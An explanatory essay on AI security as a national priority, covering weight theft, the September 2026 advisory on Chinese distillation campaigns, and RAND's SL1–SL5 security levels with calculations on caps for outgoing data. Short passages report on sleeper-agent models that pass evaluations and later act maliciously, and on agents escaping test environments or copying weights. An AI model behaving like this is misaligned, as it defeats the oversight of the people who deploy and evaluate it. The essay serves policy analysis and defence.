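# The cybersecurity of AI systems as a national priority and as an international obligation

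## What has to be protected and why states care

The cybersecurity of AI systems is the protection of AI models, and of the know-how, data and machines behind them, against theft, tampering and disruption. It began as a research specialty. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early researchers mostly studied inputs that fool a classifier and corrupted training data, and assumed that a model was a narrow component doing a bounded job such as fraud detection. A single general-purpose model can now underlie an organisation's software development, customer service and decision-making at once. Governments increasingly regard the most capable of these models, called frontier models, as assets to defend against foreign states, but a small number of private companies own most of them.

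### What an attacker can go after

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are the asset that gets the most attention. Anyone who copies the files that hold them can run the model, given enough chips. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes them as the whole training investment in compact, executable form, which a competitor could reuse for almost no additional cost. The paper contrasts training, which tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under tight control, with serving a model to the public, which spreads the same unchanged file across rented chips and shared data centres.

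The large file size of a model's weights helps the defender. In his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage estimated that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes. Almost nobody who uses a model, even inside the company, needs direct access to that file, so an engineer can cap outbound data and still let questions and answers through.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better, are harder to guard because they are held in code, in documents and in people's heads. An employee can memorise one and pass it on in a sentence or two, and employees often change companies. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these insights would cost too much and would rather concentrate on weights. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, want security standards for training methods, architectural innovations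 and evaluation results, which they think might have strategic value beyond the weights themselves. Both positions seem defensible. An insight is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power to train a model with it, but a rival state may well have that power.

Training data is a target for theft because good data is expensive to assemble and may include private or secret material. It is also a target for deliberate corruption, known as data poisoning, because a model learns whatever the data contains. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, covers data poisoning and other attacks, including evasion (inputs that make a finished model err), privacy breaches (extracting information about the data or the model) and abuse (repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends).

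Several of these attacks don't require a break-in, because a deployed model accepts text from strangers. A user can try to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read (prompt injection). A competitor can also collect a model's outputs at scale, against its owner's terms, to train another model (a distillation attack). Brundage thought distillation was hard to prevent without making the product less useful, but he doubted that a distilled copy would always be good enough to remove the reason to steal the original weights.

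The last things to protect are the chips and the buildings that house them. A large data centre can't be hidden or moved quickly. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to US defence and intelligence agencies, set out an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks, through data pipelines and models, to applications.

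### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it. A US federal statute defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an occurrence that jeopardises "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information or an information system". NSPM-11 applies the same three terms to AI. It defines AI security as the use of suitable safeguards at every layer of the technology stack to preserve these properties, "from design through deployment".

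The theft of weights is the clearest example of a loss of confidentiality. It is also hard to undo, because a company cannot recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring, because the owner of a copied file still has the file, may never notice the copying, and has little reason to announce it.

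The standard example of an integrity failure is a poisoned model. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that appear harmless in evaluations and later behave maliciously. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, raised the possibility that China could use such techniques against models meant for US infrastructure or defence. The researchers planted the behaviour in models they controlled, so their experiment tested whether a tampered model could pass inspection. It did not test whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a company's training process, which depends on the company's ordinary security.

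War has already disrupted the availability of cloud services. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, which no software defence could have prevented. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the Emirati region's three zones went offline. It cited the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Banking, payment and delivery services went down. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's model, on Amazon's cloud, but the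 military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

### Two neighbouring problems

Public debate tends to confuse AI security with the defence of everyone else, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, against attackers who use AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations, separates the two. It has one focus area for securing the components of AI systems, another for thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and a third for defenders' use of AI.

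The other is containment: keeping AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, inside the test environments and task limits that their developers set. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA), distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", in which an AI system is the source of the trouble and nobody told it to act that way. The agencies therefore do not treat an outsider's hijacking of an agent by prompt injection as primarily a control incident, because the agent was acting on someone's instructions. The title uses "super intelligence" because President Trump, in an executive order of September 2026, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, or SI.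 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found the change only partly carried out.

The categories overlap. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another firm's computers has caused both kinds of incident, and the agencies advise developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. A stolen model that is good at hacking can be used to attack hospitals. But the remedies differ, so a government can promise one without addressing the others. Guards and access controls that keep spies out of a laboratory may do little to contain an agent, and patching a hospital's software does not protect model weights.

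The term "AI security" has no settled meaning. Gekker and colleagues use it for all three problems, and note that some people use it for the place of AI in national strategy generally. The NSPM-11 definition is narrower and covers the protection of AI systems.

### The reasons governments give

Governments most often speak of a strategic lead. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and the Cipher Brief article explains how theft would erode such an advantage. The article focuses on internal models, which a company has built but not yet released. It argues that China could use a stolen internal model to strengthen its military and cyber operations, speed up its own research, and sidestep US controls on chip exports by compressing the model into smaller, cheaper ones.

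The argument assumes that a lead exists, that it lasts long enough to matter and that it depends on things that can be stolen. Each assumption is open to question. The article itself estimated that China was only seven to ten months behind in early 2025, and a stolen model becomes outdated as quickly as any other. The thief would also need chips to run the model for many users, and chips can't be downloaded. The argument is strongest for models that can do AI research themselves, because stealing one such model could help the thief keep up afterwards.

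Another worry is that stolen models will be misused. As Bengio and colleagues point out, someone who steals weights gets the model without the developer's safeguards or commercial constraints. Filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on the developer's servers, and a thief would run the model on other servers. Theft adds to the danger only if the model can do something dangerous that the thief could not do already. It adds little where there is a comparable open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese military already uses American open models, according to the Cipher Brief. The worry is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which have no free substitute yet.

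Governments also fear sabotage of AI systems that armies and infrastructure depend on. Tampering with a model does less harm if a ministry can quickly switch to another. NSPM-11 criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces rely. This concern is wider than hacking because it includes disruption by the supplier, which the usual remedies for hacking do not address.

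The last reason states care is that they depend on private firms to guard something of national importance. Many analysts think that these firms, left alone, lack the incentive to guard it as well as the country would want.

### Why a firm may spend too little on security

A market failure occurs when people acting sensibly in their own interest leave everyone collectively worse off. Applied to AI security, the argument starts with the company, which bears the full burden of its own protection. According to Brundage, most of that burden is lost speed rather than spending on hardware and staff. Fewer employees can contribute to the project when access to the weights is restricted, and fewer people look at each problem when teams may not discuss their methods.

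Brundage judged in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in the main competition, so no company could sustain a measure that halved its research speed unless its rivals adopted it too.

A company may lose business after a theft. But if the public never hears of the breach, users and national security suffer the damage and the company bears no direct loss. Suppose that a safeguard costs c and lowers the probability of theft by p, and that a theft would cost the company F and everyone else S. The company gains from buying the safeguard only if pF is greater than c, while society gains if p(F + S) is greater than c. The company will therefore not buy safeguards that cost between pF and p(F + S), even though society would benefit from them.

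A hypothetical firm could spend $100 million on a security measure that cuts the chance of a theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the firm $1 billion and others $9 billion. The firm declines because the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million, even though it would reduce those of society as a whole by $500 million.

Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, so the shortfall should be worst at the highest level, defence against the most capable states, which the research institute RAND calls SL5. Firms also invent too few better safeguards, because a firm that pays to develop one cannot keep all of the benefit when others copy it. NSPM-11 tells agencies to seek partnerships with companies that may include security research which "the private sector cannot undertake alone".

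I think a firm's own loss from theft, F, depends on who the thief is. The weights are many AI companies' entire product, as *CloakLM* stresses, and theft by a competitor could wipe out the advantage they confer. F is then large, which gives firms a strong reason to protect themselves without any help. But a foreign intelligence service that quietly runs a stolen model takes no customers, so F may be small in the cases where the public loss is large.

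Incentives are only half of the case. Firms cannot buy some of what they would need against a hostile state, such as counterintelligence, classified warnings and the authority to designate a secure site. Gekker and colleagues treat this as a reason for partnership with government, since a subsidy can make a firm more willing to defend itself but cannot provide these things. Some of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND told its independent reviewers about the conflict before they read the paper. Brundage had made much the same argument about incentives a year earlier.

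More security has drawbacks for the state too. Brundage notes that American AI companies rely on many non-citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone could destroy the advantage the rule was meant to protect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, points out that if the loser of an AI race can steal the winner's model, the outcome matters less to both. Securing the weights raises the stakes, which might lead rivals to race harder. The post presents this as one plausible effect and does not conclude that better security is harmful overall.

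A government can remove part of the competitive penalty by imposing the same requirements on every firm in its jurisdiction, but it cannot impose them on firms abroad. Companies cannot negotiate with foreign states on their own behalf.

### Kinds of commitment

The many promises that governments and companies have made about AI security vary widely in legal force. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds the people and companies it covers, and a court or regulator can usually penalise those who break it. A treaty, once in force, binds the states that have joined it, and they owe its duties to one another. It generally applies to a company only through the domestic law of one of those states.

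The Bletchley Declaration, which followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, named cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. It is a political declaration rather than a treaty, so it created no legal duty and left each government free to decide what to do.

Companies also make voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on voluntary controls (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Six firms took part, and the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). "Morally binding" is not a legal category, but a company that breaks such a pledge risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of the White House.

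A technical standard instead describes how to protect something. Engineers and agencies write controls and tests, and anyone may follow them. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are guidance of this sort, which the agencies call voluntary. They would become compulsory if a statute required them or a customer wrote them into a contract, so companies take an interest in the drafting.

Presidential directives such as NSPM-11 do not fit any of these descriptions neatly. They bind the agencies that answer to the president, but NSPM-11 gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. A later president can also replace it, just as NSPM-11 replaced an earlier directive. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

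Whether an agreement is legally binding does not determine whether anyone can check compliance. The terms themselves have to provide for verification, the means by which parties find out whether the others are keeping the agreement. A treaty may bind dozens of states without giving any of them a right to inspect, while a company may let an outside auditor into its data centre under a pledge that no court would enforce.

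## Espionage against AI companies and the warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation attacks, in which the companies allegedly trained their own models on the replies to millions of unauthorised requests. The public evidence for this is fairly detailed. There is far less evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights, although much security planning aims to prevent such theft.

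### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as debugging code, sends them to the teacher, and stores the replies. Preferably these include the intermediate reasoning (the "chain of thought"), because the student learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. The developer then discards the poor replies and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the good ones. If x is a prompt and y the teacher's reply, training lowers the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to that reply.

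The teacher model can also score answers that the student model writes itself, and further training then reinforces the answers that scored well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude in this way.

In a distillation attack, the attacker trains its own model on the answers of another, whose weights never leave the owner's servers. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, while a distiller gets only what its prompts drew out. The distiller also needs a fairly capable model to start from and the chips to train it. It has less information to train on than the owner would, because the owner can use the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, while a customer normally sees only the words the model chose. The resulting copies are similar to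 the originals and sell for less, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memorandum that they do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Taking a company's secret files is a crime under US trade-secret law, but distillation may not be. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China in April that it was uncertain whether the main anti-hacking statute, the digital copyright act or the law on economic espionage prohibits distillation (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Senators had just introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Lohn expected to help somewhat, but perhaps not enough to deter model theft. The presidential memorandum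 NSPM-11 also has a clause on distillation. Distillers often reach the models through resellers who open accounts with stolen payment cards and passwords, which is fraud whatever the courts decide about distillation.

### What the agencies alleged

The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024 from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

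The agencies allege that DeepSeek took training data on reasoning, legal work and several kinds of writing for its R1 and V3 models. They add that its much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring that data. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Alibaba allegedly wanted software engineering and customer-service dialogue for its Qwen models, while StepFun wanted coding and agentic skills. MiniMax is also said to have used Claude's programming tool for its own software development. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the allegation that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026.

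The agencies are more cautious about the role of the Chinese state. They judge that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. In the advisory, the agencies therefore accuse the companies of commercial copying that Beijing probably knew about, without alleging that Chinese intelligence officers ran the campaigns.

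Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave the company's own counts for five of them. The table shows these counts alongside the company's February figures and the targets named in the advisory. An exchange is one request and its reply.

| Company | Targets according to the US agencies | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
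|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | not included | over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | over 13 million | no count |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | not included | not included |
| Z.AI | Claude, GPT | not included | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
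| Xiaomi | not named | not included | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not named | not included | no count; bought transcripts from resellers |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, against 16 million in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection or the inclusion of more companies. The counts may also include exchanges that were never used for training. Moonshot, for instance, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic found almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period and thinks Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

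Two of the companies accused of taking American technology also exposed sensitive Chinese and Russian material to Anthropic when they forwarded customer requests. One customer, whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance, apparently believing that only Kimi would process it. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek contained live passwords for a Russian government database.

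### How good the evidence is

It seems very likely that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale. In February Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. But all three compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. The advisory has the backing of three agencies, but its entries on the individual companies list models and skills without showing how the agencies know. If the agencies relied on the American companies' data, the advisory partly repeats the same evidence.

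Some details in the warning appear inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and note that R1 came out in early 2025. Yet their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on output from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These details do not undermine the central allegation, but they suggest that not every entry in the lists is an established instance of wrongdoing.

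Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six companies responded immediately. Shepparton News reported that DeepSeek had said earlier that it had trained V3 on naturally occurring web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. That statement does not rule out unintentional use, and it does not address Claude or R1.

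Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). She said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

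China's Ministry of Commerce had made a fuller argument that summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is widespread in both countries. The technique is widespread in both, but that does not answer the complaint about unauthorised access.

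### What defenders can do, and what it costs other users

The agencies recommended that American companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the replies to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other model developers, cloud providers and resellers. Sharing matters because each company sees only part of a campaign that may run across several services.

Altering replies is the most contentious of these measures. A distiller that cannot tell good data from spoiled data may train a worse model, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that an honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse service without knowing it.

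Even an accurate detector could make this mistake often. A service might have 100,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to distillers. A detector that caught 95% of the distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, or about ten honest customers for each distiller caught. Customers whose accounts are blocked can at least complain, because they know it has happened. A company would need a much lower error rate, or a second check, before it could fairly degrade replies in secret.

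Anthropic has also made Claude show all users a summary of its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training and presumably also for customers trying to find out where an answer went wrong. With Fable 5.1, the company stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation, so some developers lose flexibility. It can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most.

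These measures may be working. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company can measure only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller. In May, Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's own plan would frighten China's laboratories.

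### The record of theft proper

The clearest cases of stolen AI technology involve insiders. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that runs them. This evidence is stronger than any in the distillation dispute, because prosecutors had to prove their case at a contested trial. But the files concerned infrastructure, so the case provides little evidence about whether anyone has taken a model's weights.

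AI companies can also lose secrets by accident, as when the source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked around the end of March 2026. Lohn assumed that Chinese readers had combed through it and noticed a routine meant to poison models that try to copy the product. He also described Chinese programmes to recruit or coerce researchers, and the smuggling of AI chips worth billions of dollars.

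The best public statement on the theft of model weights is still the one by Bengio and colleagues, who knew of no publicly confirmed case, but it is now a year old. How reassuring it is depends on how often such thefts become public. Let p be an observer's initial estimate of the probability that a theft has happened, and q the probability that such a theft would have become public. After hearing of none, the observer should revise the estimate to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). An initial estimate of 20% falls to about 2% if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 15% if three in ten do.

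There are reasons to think q is low. A distiller has to send requests to the victim's servers, which record them, and this is partly why distillation dominates the public record. Theft of a file may leave no such trail, and the victim can keep quiet about it. Discovery can be slow even when the thief is an employee. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying files in May 2022, and they announced charges in March 2024. Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to order AI companies to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. A reporting rule would make the absence of reports more informative, but it could not reveal a theft that the company had missed.

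The past may also be a poor guide because the motives for theft are changing. Lohn told the commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. The best models now offer an advantage in hacking, and the companies that own them hold valuable lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws. Lohn argued that because Anthropic does not offer its Mythos model to the public, China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos. Restricting access to a model therefore seems to protect it from distillation but make its weights a more attractive target. RAND's security levels address how to protect those weights.

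Lohn thought China's incentives were mixed. Chinese developers compete largely by offering free models that are good enough for most purposes, and their government blocks American services and worries that foreign models might carry hidden triggers. The government might therefore hesitate to depend on a stolen model, though it could still study one. Its record gives little reason to expect restraint. Chinese hackers took intellectual property from American technology companies in Operation Aurora in 2009, and Lohn recalled that optimism about the 2015 US–China promise on commercial cyber theft has since faded.

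Congress returned to the subject in July 2026, when former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This judgement is about preparedness and could be correct even if no one has yet copied a frontier model.

### Did extraction close the gap?

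American officials and companies who claim that Chinese laboratories distilled American models often go on to claim that distillation explains how those laboratories caught up. Anthropic wrote in February that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies say that distillation makes development cheaper and significantly faster.

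The gap has not closed. In April 2026, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. The Cipher Brief had estimated seven to ten months in early 2025. These rough estimates come from different sources, so they are only weak evidence that the gap has narrowed at all. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap", in a statement Pogorelec quoted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. They may both be right, because copying a leader can keep a follower close behind but gives it no obvious way to overtake.

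It is harder to establish whether distillation is what keeps Chinese companies close to American ones. The ideal test would be to train the same model with and without the American data and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from distillation in coding, reasoning and agentic work, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. A substantial effect is therefore plausible, but we do not know how good Kimi or Qwen would have been without distillation, since their developers also have skilled researchers, chips, published research and open-weight models to draw on.

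The quantities do not settle the matter either. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions typically used to train a large language model, but a modest set of worked solutions can have a disproportionate effect late in training. In the February counts, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, although its R1 model had done the most to persuade investors that China was catching up. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable's replies probably shaped only the final stages of K3's training.

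The answer affects how much a defence against distillation can achieve. Blocking extraction should widen the American lead if Chinese progress depends mainly on it. If that progress comes mainly from Chinese research, stricter access will burden honest users for a smaller benefit. Anthropic, which has long supported controls on chip exports, argues that extraction strengthens the case for them because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips.

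An analysis in Just Security stresses the national interest in keeping extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. This argument for government action holds regardless of the size of the gap, because a copy can be useful in those systems without equaling the original.

The next generation of Chinese models may soon provide better evidence. If Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction is right, and other American companies achieve something similar, those models will have had far less American output to learn from. If they fall further behind, the case that distillation had been sustaining Chinese models would be much stronger, although any change in China's access to chips would make the comparison less clear.

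## RAND's security levels and the standard for resisting state attackers

A company that wants to protect its model weights from theft first has to decide how capable an attacker to prepare for. Most discussions of that question use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to the scale, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses it to describe protections that a government might gradually tighten.

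The 2024 study covers only the confidentiality of model weights. It does not address sabotage, outages or misuse by customers, so a company could reach a high level on this scale and still have a poisoned model.

### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, it sorted attackers into classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions. The weakest attacker is one person with some professional knowledge, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, who have several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Only a handful of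 operations in the world are in the strongest class, but the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year in the class just below it.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. Fifteen are what most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code (four), abusing genuine passwords and accounts (four), breaking the system that controls access (four) and bypassing it (three). Five are specific to AI, including extracting a model through its outputs. Of the remaining 18, seven involve physical access to buildings and machines, up to a military takeover, and five involve people whom an adversary bribes, threatens or plants. Three go through suppliers, and three rely on eavesdropping or other unusual access to data. A firm that hires only software security specialists would therefore leave much of the list uncovered.

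RAND listed a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

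A low score can still be worrying because it refers to only one operation. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

If a vector scored above 1 for some class of attacker, RAND placed the matching defence at the lowest security level meant to stop that class. Eight vectors scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled employees may ignore them.

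The scores are structured expert opinion rather than measurements. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of their views rather than a mathematical average. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about states, the attackers that concern governments most. RAND warned that the scores may understate the threat because the most advanced operations seldom become public.

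### What each level requires

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The table gives RAND's definitions in shortened form, with some typical measures.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption, a commercial cloud provider's data centre |
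| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers and never on laptops, logs of sensitive actions, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | A few central stores for the weights, restricted ways of using them, approval by two people, background checks |
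| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, stricter vetting |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematically verified hardware |

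RAND describes the top level of its scale more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the type of attacker its level is meant to resist, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the attackers at its level.

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied without gaps. SL3 adds protection against insiders, chiefly by reducing the number of people and programs that can read the weights. Researchers use the weights through software that answers their requests without giving them the file. In RAND's example, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or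 unworkable.

RAND's SL4 no longer relies on software alone to enforce the most important rules. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read them. In 2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production. A company at this level also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

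SL5 requires keeping the stored weights on a network with no outside connection and protecting them to a standard equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence. RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and an administrator recruited by a foreign intelligence service might be able to let an attacker through several of them.

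### Limits on outgoing data

The cap on outgoing data slows theft because a model's weights take up so much storage. Copying a model with N weights of b bytes each takes N × b ÷ r, where r is the rate at which data can leave. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes. Copying it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but 2,000 days, or five and a half years, if only 1 gigabyte can leave each day.

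This assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. RAND points out that models work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the original size here, and that even part of a model might provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies both shortcuts to the example.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
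| All the weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 2,000 days |
| All the weights at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 500 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 125 days |

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which reduces the 2,000 days to 200. A cap also has to apply to all users combined. As an illustration, RAND suggests giving each researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte and limiting the number of accounts to perhaps 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, enough for a whole 4-bit copy of the example model. RAND also suggests a total limit below 1% of the model's size per year, which would allow an attacker to take less than 20 gigabytes.

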